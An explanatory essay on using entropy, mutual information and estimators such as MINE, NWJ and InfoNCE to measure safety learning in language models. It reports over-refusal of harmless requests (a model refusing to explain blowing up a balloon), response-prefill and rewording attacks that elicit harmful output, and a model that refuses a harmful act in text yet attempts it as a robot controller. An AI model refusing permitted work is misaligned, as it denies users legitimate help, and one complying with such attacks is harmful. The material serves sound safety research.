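# Can information-theoretic measures show what a language model learned about safety?

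## The quantities and what they are supposed to reveal

Information theory measures uncertainty and how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Claude Shannon founded it in 1948 to work out how far a message can be compressed and how much of it can get through a noisy line. Machine-learning researchers have since used its quantities to describe what a neural network keeps from its data. Some now apply them to safety, hoping to measure how much a language model has learned about the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and to find signs of whether that learning will carry over to requests unlike those in training.

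How useful such a number is depends on whether anyone can compute it accurately for a real model, and whether the accurate value is related to how well the model learned about safety. Computing it accurately doesn't establish that relationship.

### From prompt to response

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design. The model first converts each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Both blocks add their output to the existing vector. The running total at a given position and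 layer is called the hidden state.

At the top of the stack the model converts the hidden state at the last position into one score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step as

p(next token | text so far) = softmax(W · LN(h))

where h is the final hidden state, LN rescales it, W is a matrix of learned weights with one row per token, and softmax turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A response of 300 tokens takes 300 such rounds.

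X is the prompt, Z is the representation (the hidden-state vector that the prompt produces), and S is the safety label, which classes the prompt as harmful or harmless. A model with 32 layers produces 32 hidden states at every token position, so the researcher has to choose which one to use as Z. Many use the last token of the prompt, but they still have to choose a layer. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, plotted last-token states of Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, for harmful prompts and for harmless ones that merely sound risky. The two groups were separate at layer 13 and overlapped more and more in deeper layers. A two-dimensional plot can show overlap between groups that are separate in the full space, so this only suggests that the choice of layer matters.

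### Safety training and two ways it falls short

A developer first trains a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Such a model has little tendency to refuse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two base models. An automated judge found harmful output in 69% of cases for Llama-2-7B and 85% for Gemma-7B. For the safety-trained versions, the figures were 0% and 2%.

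Safety training closes that gap. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate example responses, with refusals for harmful requests and help for harmless ones. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the objective as a weighted sum:

loss = α × (loss on refusals of harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on helpful answers to harmless requests)

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own responses, and a reward based on human preferences trains it to favour the better ones. Neither method specifies what makes a request harmful, so the model can learn to use any feature of the prompt that sorts the training examples correctly.

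Shallow safety learning is safety training that changes the model's behaviour mainly in the first few tokens of its response. Qi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to build a bomb. A safety-trained model normally refuses from the start and keeps declining, but if the user can make the response open with "Sure, here's a detailed guide", the model becomes much more likely to supply the guide. They explain that fine-tuning could produce this because people who write example refusals do not write ones that begin by complying and then break off. Reinforcement learning could also produce it, because a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful opening and so is not penalised for what would have followed. Their evidence is a token-by-token comparison with the base model. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still relies on that comparison when it describes current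 models as shallow.

Overfit safety learning fits the training examples, or surface cues in them, and fails on harmful requests of a different form. The reliance on cues is easiest to see when the model refuses a harmless request. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a small set of instructions that included 256 safety examples, each with a stock apology followed by a reason. The resulting model refused to explain how to blow up a house, but it also refused to explain how to blow up a balloon and advised caution when handling balloons. The phrase "blow up" had apparently become a shortcut, meaning a surface feature that goes with the safety label in the training data but doesn't itself make a request harmful.

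When Kim and Kim cut the apologies and trained on the reasons alone, the model answered 71% of the risky-sounding but harmless questions in one test set, up from 39%. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one benchmark and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Both training runs used the same requests, so the wording of the answers changed which features of a request the model relied on.

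Xue and colleagues rewrote harmful requests to remove the harm. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about retrieving documents legally. An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 4% of the rewritten requests before safety training and all of them after training on refusals alone. When harmless examples made up four-fifths of the training weight, it still refused 71%.

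The same fault is dangerous when a harmful request arrives without the familiar cues. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models the same hazardous tasks, first in text and then as controllers of a simulated robot. The models refused 73% of the text requests and 18–25% of the robot tasks, depending on the control method. Some of that drop came from failures of perception or reasoning, as when models mistook a doll for a bag or did not infer that a pressurised can might explode on a burner. Those failures do not explain the behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol. In every text sample, it refused to stab a baby doll. As a robot controller with the same list of objects in its prompt, it identified the doll as its target and attempted the stab in every trial.

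Shallowness concerns which part of the response the training changed, and overfitting concerns which prompts trigger the trained behaviour. A model with shallow training might recognise a harmful request however it is worded, but still comply if someone else writes the start of its response. An overfitted model might refuse throughout its response, but only when the request contains the word "bomb". The two faults may have a common cause. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compares training on one fixed refusal, on one fixed and irrelevant sentence, and on safe replies specific to each prompt. Learning the fixed refusal resembled learning the irrelevant sentence. To give every harmful request the same apology, a model needs only one yes-or-no fact about the prompt, which is at most one bit.

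### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

The entropy of the label is the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the model:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

The sum runs over the possible labels, and p(s) is the share of prompts with label s. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits; natural logarithms give nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. Witten (2018) derives the formula by counting in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*. For large N, there are roughly 2^(N·H) different strings of N labels with these shares, so identifying the one that occurred takes about N·H bits.

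Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about the label that remains, on average, once the representation is known:

H(S|Z) = Σ p(z) H(S|Z = z)

Mutual information is the difference between the two, the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about S:

I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

If 500 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, the label that marks each prompt as harmful or harmless has an entropy of one bit. This example compares three models and assumes, for simplicity, that each model's representation has only two states, A and B.

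| Representation | Harmful prompts in state A | Harmless prompts in state A | Remaining uncertainty (bits) | Label information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates the prompts perfectly | 500 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Right 90% of the time | 450 | 50 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Unrelated to harm | 250 | 250 | 1 | 0 |

In the middle row, a prompt that produces state A is harmful with probability 0.9. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits, and it is the same for state B. So a representation that is right nine times in ten holds only a little over half of the available information.

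A classifier can be accurate even when its answers hold no information about the label. If only 100 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, for example, a classifier that always answers "harmless" is right 90% of the time. The label's entropy in that case is 0.47 bits, so even a perfect representation could not hold more than 0.47 bits of information about it. A figure for label information therefore means little unless the proportion of harmful prompts is also reported.

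KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution, P, departs from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(i) log₂ [p(i) / q(i)]

Witten interprets the divergence, D, as a measure of how quickly evidence discredits a wrong theory. If a theory predicts Q and the truth is P, then after N observations the theory assigns the observed outcome a probability of about 2^(−N·D). The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It also depends on their order, so the divergence of a 90:10 split from a 50:50 split is 0.53 bits, while the divergence of a 50:50 split from a 90:10 split is 0.74 bits.

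The 0.53 matches the number in the table because mutual information is the average divergence between the odds on the label after seeing Z and the odds before. Here, seeing state A or B moves those odds from even to nine to one. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent form, the divergence between the joint distribution of the two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Many estimators, which approximate such quantities from samples, compare true pairs with shuffled ones.

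Researchers can also use divergence to compare two language models directly. Given the same prompt and the same response so far, a base model and its safety-trained version each produce a probability distribution over the next token. The divergence between those distributions at each position shows where in the response safety training changed the predictions.

### What each measure is meant to show

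Work on safety learning uses four kinds of measure. The first, input information, I(X;Z), measures how much the representation Z retains about the particular prompt X. The hope is that a low value, at a given level of performance, is evidence against overfitting, because a model that discards irrelevant detail has learned a general rule. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to large language models and compares training to MP3 compression, which discards sounds people cannot hear.

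Label information, I(S;Z), should show whether the model internally distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts, regardless of how it responds to them. Token-by-token divergence from the base model should show how far the effects of safety training extend into the response. A curve that falls close to zero after a few tokens would indicate shallow learning.

The fourth kind of quantity accounts for difficulty. Usable information counts only what a stated family of probes can extract, where probes are small classifiers that read a property off the hidden states. Researchers hope it will show whether the model represents the distinction in a form it could easily act on. Description length is the number of bits needed to specify data, labels or a program that reaches a given performance. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues,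 2026) uses the program version, which safety researchers hope will show how much training actually added to the base model.

### The standard of judgement

A measure has to meet three conditions before anyone should rely on it for a verdict on safety learning.

The estimate must be close to the true value. In the 1,000-prompt example, the representation had two states, so anyone could get the value by counting. A real hidden state has thousands of dimensions and almost every prompt produces a different one, so researchers have to use an estimator. Foresti and colleagues tested several kinds of estimator on problems with known answers and found that none performed best on every problem.

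The true value must also differ between good and poor safety learning. Suppose we knew the exact label information for two models, one that recognises harm and one that recognises the phrase "blow up". If the two values were the same, they would not show which model had learned to recognise harm.

Finally, the value must predict behaviour on shifted data (test data that differ in source, wording or form from the data used for training or fitting) better than a simple behavioural test does. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They put 370 harmful requests to five models in five forms: the standard English wording, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages and an indirect question. Depending on the model, 5–13% of the requests drew a safe response in the standard wording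 and an unsafe one in at least one other form. Repeating the standard wording five times on two of the models produced no new unsafe responses, so chance does not explain the change. The test requires 1,850 prompts per model and an automated judge, but no access to hidden states.

Testing with reworded requests also has limits. The same Chinese machine-translation tools produced three of the four rewordings, and all four test only chat requests. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but refused none of its trials on a physical robot. If a measurement of the model's hidden states, taken from text prompts alone, could distinguish it from a model whose refusals carry over to the robot, developers would have a warning that the text tests did not provide.

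## What the definitions imply before anything is estimated

Some properties of mutual information follow from its definition, regardless of the model or the amount of data. They limit how well even a perfectly accurate measurement could show what a model learned about safety.

### Safety training cannot add label information

Suppose a researcher runs a fixed set of labelled prompts through a model. The model computes its hidden state from the prompt and never receives the label, so anything the hidden state reveals about the label was already in the prompt. This is the data processing inequality:

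I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;X)

To prove it, split the information that X and Z together hold about S in two ways:

I(S;X,Z) = I(S;X) + I(S;Z|X) = I(S;Z) + I(S;X|Z)

Here I(S;Z|X) is the information Z adds about S once X is known. A deterministic model computes Z from X alone, so this term is zero. The last term, I(S;X|Z), cannot be negative, so I(S;X) is at least as large as I(S;Z).

If each prompt has a single label, harmful or harmless, and half the prompts are harmful, the prompts hold exactly one bit about the label. Neither the base model nor its safety-trained version can then hold more than one bit about it. Safety training cannot raise this limit, because it changes the weights and leaves the prompts and their labels the same.

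Training can still change how much of that bit the model discards, how easily later steps can extract it, and whether the response depends on it. Qi and colleagues compared base and safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B. Both versions could retain the full bit even if only the safety-trained one used it to refuse.

How easy information is to read can matter a great deal even when the amount of information stays the same. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove that an ideal classifier, which knows the true probabilities, never gains from processing the data first. They then study a classifier that learns by averaging the training examples in each class and assigns a new point to the nearer average. The data form two round clouds of points, one for each class. They prove that when both classes have the same number of training examples, a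 suitable projection onto fewer dimensions lowers the expected error for any finite number of examples.

With 4,000 dimensions, ten training examples per class and cloud centres four standard deviations apart, their formula gives the classifier an error rate of about 39%. After a projection onto 100 dimensions that keeps the centres equally far apart, the error rate falls to about 10%. An ideal classifier would be wrong 2.3% of the time in either case. The projection helps because it removes 3,900 directions in which the averages contained only noise. Turgeman and Tirer also show how to find such a projection from unlabelled data, so a distinction can become easier to read before anyone has labelled an example.

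### A scrambled distinction counts the same as a clear one

A transformation that can be undone does not change how much information a representation holds. The data processing inequality applies in both directions, so neither the original nor the transformed representation can hold more than the other. Foresti and colleagues give this as a theorem for any one-to-one transformation with a well-behaved inverse.

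A model could store two facts about each prompt. A is 1 if the prompt is harmful, and B is 1 if it has an odd number of letters. Another model could store B and C, where C is 1 if A and B differ. Comparing B with C recovers A, so both models hold the full bit about harm.

Their layouts are very different, though. In the A-and-B model, a probe only has to look at A. In the B-and-C model, it needs both parts, because neither alone reveals anything about harm if exactly half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones have odd lengths. When B is plotted against C, the harmful prompts sit at two opposite corners of a square and the harmless ones at the other two, so no straight line separates them. *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources* (2026) extends this idea by describing a recoding that preserves all the information, yet a reader who can inspect only a limited part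 of it does no better than guessing.

*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) constructs pairs of small networks with identical input information and label information. In one pair, both networks separate two classes perfectly. A single threshold is enough to tell the classes apart from the first network's output, but the second network's output alternates between the classes and needs a more complex rule.

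Another of their pairs more closely resembles the problem of overfit safety learning. The two networks give the same output for every input in the data, so mutual information computed on those data must be the same for both. They differ only in the gaps between those inputs. A little noise can push an input into a gap, where one network's output changes abruptly and the other's does not. Two language models could likewise agree on every prompt in a test set but respond differently to rewordings of those prompts.

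### Input information is either infinite or constant

In a deterministic network, the exact value of the input information usually cannot show that the model has discarded irrelevant detail, although researchers hope that a low value will.

If a network doubles an input drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, knowing the output to ten binary digits gives about ten bits of information about the input, and knowing it to a hundred digits gives about a hundred. This continues without limit, so the mutual information between input and output is infinite. Amjad and Geiger prove the same for a large class of networks with continuous inputs. Their result holds for almost every choice of weights when the network uses common activation functions (the functions that neurons apply to their summed inputs), such as tanh, the sigmoid or leaky ReLU. Ordinary ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so it can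 lose enough detail to make the mutual information finite. Amjad and Geiger argue that when the true value is infinite, an estimate reflects the estimator and the dataset more than the network.

Prompts are different because they consist of tokens from a finite vocabulary, up to a maximum length. Their entropy is therefore finite, and so is the input information, I(X;Z). In a deterministic model, the prompt determines the hidden state, so I(X;Z) equals the entropy of Z. If every prompt also has its own hidden state, that entropy equals the entropy of the prompts. For 1,000 different, equally weighted prompts, I(X;Z) is then log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits, whatever the model has learned.

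So the question is whether different prompts ever share a hidden state. Some operations inside a language model map different vectors to the same result. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that this makes the models non-invertible for arbitrary vectors, but they can still be invertible on the token sequences they actually receive.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. ("Injective" means that no two inputs share an output.) For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their hidden states is an analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as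 a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues find one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different hidden states, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same hidden state.

The probability of a collision is still zero after any finite number of training steps. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of possible weights, but it does not flatten a region with volume into a set with zero volume. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and step sizes between 0 and 1. A person could still force a collision, for example by giving two words in the vocabulary the same vector.

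The experiments agree with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in several models and found no identical pairs. They also recovered the exact text of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from the hidden states at every position in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. They conclude that when a probe fails to find information about the prompt, the hidden states still contain it.

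For the measures of safety learning, the theorem implies

I(X;Z) = H(X) and I(S;Z) = I(S;X)

Neither right-hand side depends on the model. The theorem also covers random weights before any training, so an untrained model has the same input information and the same label information as it does after safety training. Neither exact value can therefore show whether a model learned safety well, poorly, or not at all.

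The theorem treats weights and hidden states as real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers round them. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the argument to every layer but notes that it does not cover training that clips values or updates weights at low precision. Von Strauss tested Llama-3 and Qwen models on prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts and found no collisions at the usual 16-bit precision, or after rounding the hidden states to 8 bits per number. Rounding them to 4 bits, which leaves about 16 levels, produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mainly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in 4-bit models, but they rounded the weights, so the hidden states could still take finer values.

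Even when two prompts collide, meaning they share a hidden state, the totals barely change. With N equally likely prompts, one collision lowers input information by 2/N bits. For 10,000 prompts, that is 0.0002 bits out of 13.3. The collision removes no label information if both prompts have the same label.

### When the prompt determines the label

The information bottleneck is a method for finding representations that hold as much information about the label as possible for a given amount of information about the input. It is also central to a dispute over whether networks compress their inputs as they learn. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) examines what happens when the input fully determines the label. Any dataset in which each prompt appears once, with one label, meets this condition.

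Picture a chart with input information on the horizontal axis and label information on the vertical axis. Label information cannot exceed input information, and with balanced labels it cannot exceed one bit. The best achievable values therefore rise along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and then stay level. To explore this curve, researchers usually maximise

I(S;Z) − β × I(X;Z)

and vary β, the penalty on input information, between 0 and 1. On the diagonal, each extra bit of input information brings one extra bit of label information and costs only β. So every β between the two extremes leads to the corner at (1, 1), and the researcher never finds the solutions in between.

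A point on the curve can also belong to a useless representation. Suppose a variable copies the safety label half the time, at random, and is blank otherwise. It holds half a bit of information about the label and half a bit about the input, and no variable with that much information about the input can hold more about the label. Yet it does not group requests by the kind of harm, or by anything else. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that for any interesting representation on the curve, there is a trivial one like this with the same amounts of label and input information.

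They saw something similar when they trained a network on images of handwritten digits. One nearly optimal solution put the ones in one cluster, the sevens in another, and the other eight digits in a third. Other runs with the same settings grouped the digits differently.

If a network's last hidden layer allows it to classify every example correctly, that layer must hold all the label information. By the data processing inequality, each earlier layer must hold at least as much, and no layer can hold more than the label's entropy. The exact label information is therefore the same in every layer. Where injectivity holds, this is true even if the classifier makes mistakes. The growing overlap that Chen and colleagues saw in the deeper layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat would then have to come from how the model arranges the information.

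All three results hold approximately when the prompt almost determines the label, as when annotators disagree about a small share of the requests.

### The trigger-word example

Suppose a model's representation records only whether the prompt contains the word "bomb". A researcher tests it on 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful. The word appears in 475 of the harmful prompts and 25 of the harmless ones, so its presence agrees with the safety label 95% of the time. The label information is

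I(S;Z) = 1 + 0.95 log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.71 bits

The researcher then changes the prompts and leaves the model alone.

| Relation between word and harm | Harmful prompts with the word | Harmless prompts with the word | Label information (bits) | Accuracy of refusing whenever the word appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 475 | 25 | 0.71 | 95% |
| Weaker | 375 | 125 | 0.19 | 75% |
| Broken | 250 | 250 | 0 | 50% |
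| Reversed | 25 | 475 | 0.71 | 5% |

Once the word is equally common in both groups, the representation carries no information about the label, even though the model's weights haven't changed. If the relation reverses, perhaps because most of the harmless prompts are questions about wartime history, the information returns to 0.71 bits. Someone who knew about the reversal could still predict the label from the word, but a model that refuses whenever the word appears would be wrong 95% of the time.

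Label information depends on the data distribution, meaning how often each prompt occurs with each label, and on how the model turns prompts into hidden states, which is the only part that training affects. Because the value depends on the data distribution, a value measured on prompts from the training source cannot be used to predict the value on prompts from elsewhere, and comparing two models requires using the same prompts for both.

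The full hidden state of a real language model records the rest of the prompt as well as the word. If no two prompts produce the same hidden state, its exact label information is one bit in every row of the table, even if the model's refusals depend on the word alone. To see the difference, a researcher would have to isolate the part of the hidden state that drives refusals and then guess which cue to break.

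### Noise, rounding and restricted decoders

These constant and infinite values arise because the definition counts every difference between hidden states, however small. Researchers commonly respond by making small differences count for less, so that the result depends on what the model has learned, but it then also depends on how they choose to reduce those differences' influence.

*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) describes networks that add Gaussian noise to the output of every neuron. The noise makes nearby hidden states hard to tell apart, so the information they carry about the input is finite and changes during training. The paper reports that these networks generalise about as well as deterministic ones and learn similar representations. In these networks, a fall in input information reflects examples with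 the same label clustering together.

Adding noise makes the measured information depend on the scale of the hidden states. Suppose harmful prompts produce the value +1 and harmless ones −1, in equal numbers, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The noisy value holds 0.49 bits about the label. Doubling the hidden values and halving them again at the next step leaves the model's responses unchanged but raises the noisy measurement to 0.91 bits.

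Scale varies in practice. Von Strauss found that hidden-state vectors grow longer with depth in every model tested, often sharply in the final layers. If a researcher adds the same amount of noise to each layer only when measuring, a deep layer can appear to hold more information than the layers that produced it. Geiger (2020) therefore warns in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* that estimates need not obey the data processing inequality.

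Rounding hidden states into bins has much the same effect as adding noise, with wider bins acting like more noise. Geiger illustrates this with 512 data points from four equally common classes, each forming a cluster in a two-dimensional space. When the bins are narrower than the gaps between clusters but wider than the spacing between points within a cluster, estimated label information is close to its maximum of two bits and estimated input information is low. If the bins are very wide, nearly all the points fall into the same bin and both estimates fall towards zero. If they are very narrow, almost every point gets its own bin, so estimated input information approaches log₂ 512, or nine bits.

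For a language model with a 4,096-dimensional hidden state, even two bins per dimension would create 2^4,096 cells. Most prompts could then occupy separate cells, and the estimate would again be close to the constant that binning was meant to avoid.

A measure can also restrict the reader of the hidden state. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) traces several paradoxes of information theory partly to the theory's assumption of an observer with unlimited computing power, and proposes a measure of what a limited observer can learn from data. Usable information similarly restricts the observer to a stated family of probes. Amjad and Geiger consider a very simple reader, a fixed threshold on the network's output. In one of their examples, the threshold extracts the full bit from a clear layout and nothing from a scrambled one. But it extracts the same amount of information from a robust network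 and a fragile one if both classify the given data correctly.

With a restricted reader, the result depends on which reader the researcher allows and, if the reader has to learn, on how many examples it gets. It still depends on the prompts too. If the representation records only the trigger word, even the simplest probe can extract 0.71 bits from the original 1,000 prompts, but no probe can extract anything once the word is equally common in both groups.

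## Proved limits on estimating mutual information

The examples so far started from known probabilities. A researcher studying a real model has only a sample, so they have to estimate mutual information from it. There are proofs of how inaccurate an estimator can be, even when it uses a perfectly trained network.

### Counting finds information that is not there

The simplest estimator sorts hidden states into bins and counts how often each bin occurs with each label. It then puts those frequencies into the formula for mutual information as if they were the true probabilities. The result, called a plug-in estimate, is too high on average.

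The error arises because small samples understate entropy. Ten tosses of a fair coin usually don't split five and five, and every other split has an entropy below the coin's true entropy of one bit. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves that the plug-in entropy is too low on average. For N samples of a variable with K possible values, the shortfall is about (K − 1)/(2N) nats.

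Mutual information equals the entropy of the bins plus the entropy of the labels, minus the entropy of the two together. The combination has the most possible values, so its entropy has the largest shortfall, and subtracting too small a number leaves too large a result. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, works out the total for r bins, s labels and n samples:

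average error ≈ [(rs − 1) − (r − 1) − (s − 1)] / 2n = (r − 1)(s − 1) / 2n nats

With 100 bins, two labels and 1,000 samples, the error is 99/2,000 nats, or about 0.07 bits. Hidden states with no relation to harm would appear to hold 0.07 bits about it. Bâ connects the error to Wilks' theorem, which gives the approximate distribution of the estimate when the two variables are independent. In this example the estimate's standard deviation is about 0.01 bits, so the spurious information would appear in practically every run. If two models are measured with the same prompts and fill the same number of bins, their errors are roughly equal and largely cancel in a comparison. If one model fills more bins, it gets a higher score for that reason alone.

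The first-order Miller–Madow correction subtracts (r − 1)(s − 1)/2n from the estimate and works when there are many samples per bin. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applies it to label information in neural networks. With fewer than 0.05 cells per sample, the correction averaged 0.11 bits, which was less than the variation between training runs. With more than 0.3 cells per sample, it averaged 3.7 bits, and some corrected values fell as low as −3.2 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative. Other standard corrections failed in the same conditions, but they gave possible values, so the failure was not visible in the estimates themselves.

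Raw hidden states are an extreme case. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts falls into its own bin and a coin toss decides each label. Every bin then contains one label, so counting gives about one bit of label information when the true value is zero. The correction removes 0.72 bits, which leaves an estimate of 0.28 bits.

Counting becomes practical if the hidden states are compressed first. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained a network to replace groups of hidden states with codes from a small codebook, then counted how often pairs of codes occurred together. The resulting estimate of mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of codes, and the compression discards some information. They therefore compare values within one experiment and do not interpret the absolute values.

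### Barber–Agakov: predicting one variable from the other

Other estimators train a neural network and use its output in a formula whose true average cannot exceed the mutual information. David Barber and Felix Agakov published one such lower bound in 2003. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) shows how to derive several later bounds from it.

In the formulas below, E_true is an average over true pairs, in which z is the hidden state that prompt x produced. E_shuffled is an average over pairs in which x and z come from different draws. Logarithms are natural, so the results are in nats. Mutual information is

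I(X;Z) = E_true[log p(x|z) − log p(x)]

Nobody knows p(x|z), the true probability of a prompt given its hidden state. A network can learn to predict the prompt, and q(x|z) is the probability it assigns. Putting q in place of p gives

I(X;Z) = H(X) + E_true[log q(x|z)] + average of D(p(x|z)‖q(x|z))

The divergence at the end measures how wrong the network is. It cannot be negative, so dropping it leaves the Barber–Agakov bound:

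I(X;Z) ≥ H(X) + E_true[log q(x|z)]

The bound's bias equals the divergence it drops, which is zero for a perfect predictor. Its variance is usually modest because the researcher only has to estimate an average of the network's log-probabilities from samples. The bound is difficult to use for input information because it requires H(X), the entropy of all the prompts that users might send.

### Donsker–Varadhan and MINE

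A change in how the network makes its prediction removes H(X). The network now gives a score f(x,z) to any pair, and the prediction becomes

q(x|z) = p(x) · e^f(x,z) / C(z)

where C(z) is the average of e^f(x,z) over prompts drawn without regard to z. It makes the probabilities add up to one. In the Barber–Agakov bound, the p(x) inside q cancels H(X), which leaves

I(X;Z) ≥ E_true[f] − average of log C(z)

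The average of a set of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average (an instance of Jensen's inequality). Subtracting the larger of the two keeps the bound valid and gives the Donsker–Varadhan bound:

I(X;Z) ≥ E_true[f] − log E_shuffled[e^f]

MINE, the Mutual Information Neural Estimator, trains a network, called a critic, to maximize the right-hand side. The critic learns to score true pairs high and shuffled pairs low. The best critic scores each pair as the logarithm of how many times more often it occurs than it would by chance, plus any constant, and the bound then equals the true mutual information.

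The guarantee holds for the exact averages, but MINE has to estimate them from samples. The logarithm of a sample average is too low on average, again by Jensen's inequality, so MINE subtracts too little. Poole and colleagues point out that its estimates are therefore neither upper nor lower bounds on mutual information.

Overfitting can cause much larger errors. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider a critic that gives every sampled true pair its maximum score, F, and every sampled shuffled pair zero. The formula then gives F, however large F is and however little mutual information there is. But the critic might also give F to one shuffled pair in N without this showing up in the sample, because N samples miss an event that rare at least a quarter of the time. In that case, the true value of the second term is at least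 F − log N, so the true value of the bound is at most log N.

### NWJ

The NWJ bound, named after XuanLong Nguyen, Martin Wainwright and Michael Jordan, avoids the logarithm of a sample average. For any positive number C, log C is at most C/e. Using this on log C(z) gives

I(X;Z) ≥ E_true[f] − E_shuffled[e^(f − 1)]

The critic has the same role as in MINE, except that its additive constant now matters. The best score is one plus the logarithm of the ratio. For a fixed critic and fresh samples, the average estimate equals the right-hand side, so it never exceeds the true value. With the best critic, the estimate is unbiased.

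The NWJ estimator can be correct on average and still give useless single estimates. Suppose X takes a million equally likely values and Z is an exact copy of it, so the true mutual information is log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. Suppose also that NWJ has the perfect critic and uses 1,000 shuffled pairs per run. Each shuffled pair has a one-in-a-million chance of matching, so about 999 runs in 1,000 contain no match and return 14.8 nats. Roughly one run in 1,000 contains a match and returns about −985 nats. The average over all runs is correct, but someone who does only a few runs will probably see only the overestimate.

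Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that this problem is general. Let r be the ratio between a pair's true probability and its probability by chance. Over shuffled pairs, r averages 1. Its square, averaged over shuffled pairs, equals r averaged over true pairs, and by Jensen's inequality that is at least e^I, where I is the true information. The variance of r is therefore at least e^I − 1. With n shuffled pairs and the perfect critic,

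variance of NWJ ≥ (e^I − 1) / n

MINE has the same limit when n is large. If the true information is b bits, e^I equals 2^b, so each additional bit roughly doubles the minimum variance.

| True information (bits) | Smallest possible standard deviation of NWJ with 1,000 shuffled pairs (bits) | Shuffled pairs needed for a standard deviation of 0.1 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | about 200 |
| 10 | 1.5 | about 210,000 |
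| 20 | 47 | about 220 million |

These figures assume the perfect critic. Song and Ermon note that another critic could have a smaller variance, but its bound would be looser.

### InfoNCE and its ceiling

InfoNCE sets the critic a matching task. It takes a batch of K true pairs and, for each hidden state, scores all K prompts. Its formula is

I(X;Z) ≥ E[ log ( e^f(xᵢ,zᵢ) / average over j of e^f(xⱼ,zᵢ) ) ]

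where i is the true match and j runs over the whole batch. The value is high when the critic scores the right prompt far above the others.

Poole and colleagues derive InfoNCE from NWJ. The additional K − 1 prompts are independent of the hidden state, so including them does not change the mutual information. The derivation uses 1 + log(e^f/m) as the NWJ critic, where m is the average of e^f over the batch. NWJ then subtracts the average of e^f/m over unrelated pairs. The average of e^f/m over the K prompts in a batch is exactly 1 by the definition of m, so the subtracted term cancels the 1 in the critic and leaves InfoNCE.

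The average in the denominator includes the numerator as one of its K terms. Every term is positive, so the denominator is at least 1/K of the numerator. The ratio therefore cannot exceed K, and the estimate cannot exceed log K. At a batch size of 64, the limit is 6 bits, even with a perfect critic and unlimited training data.

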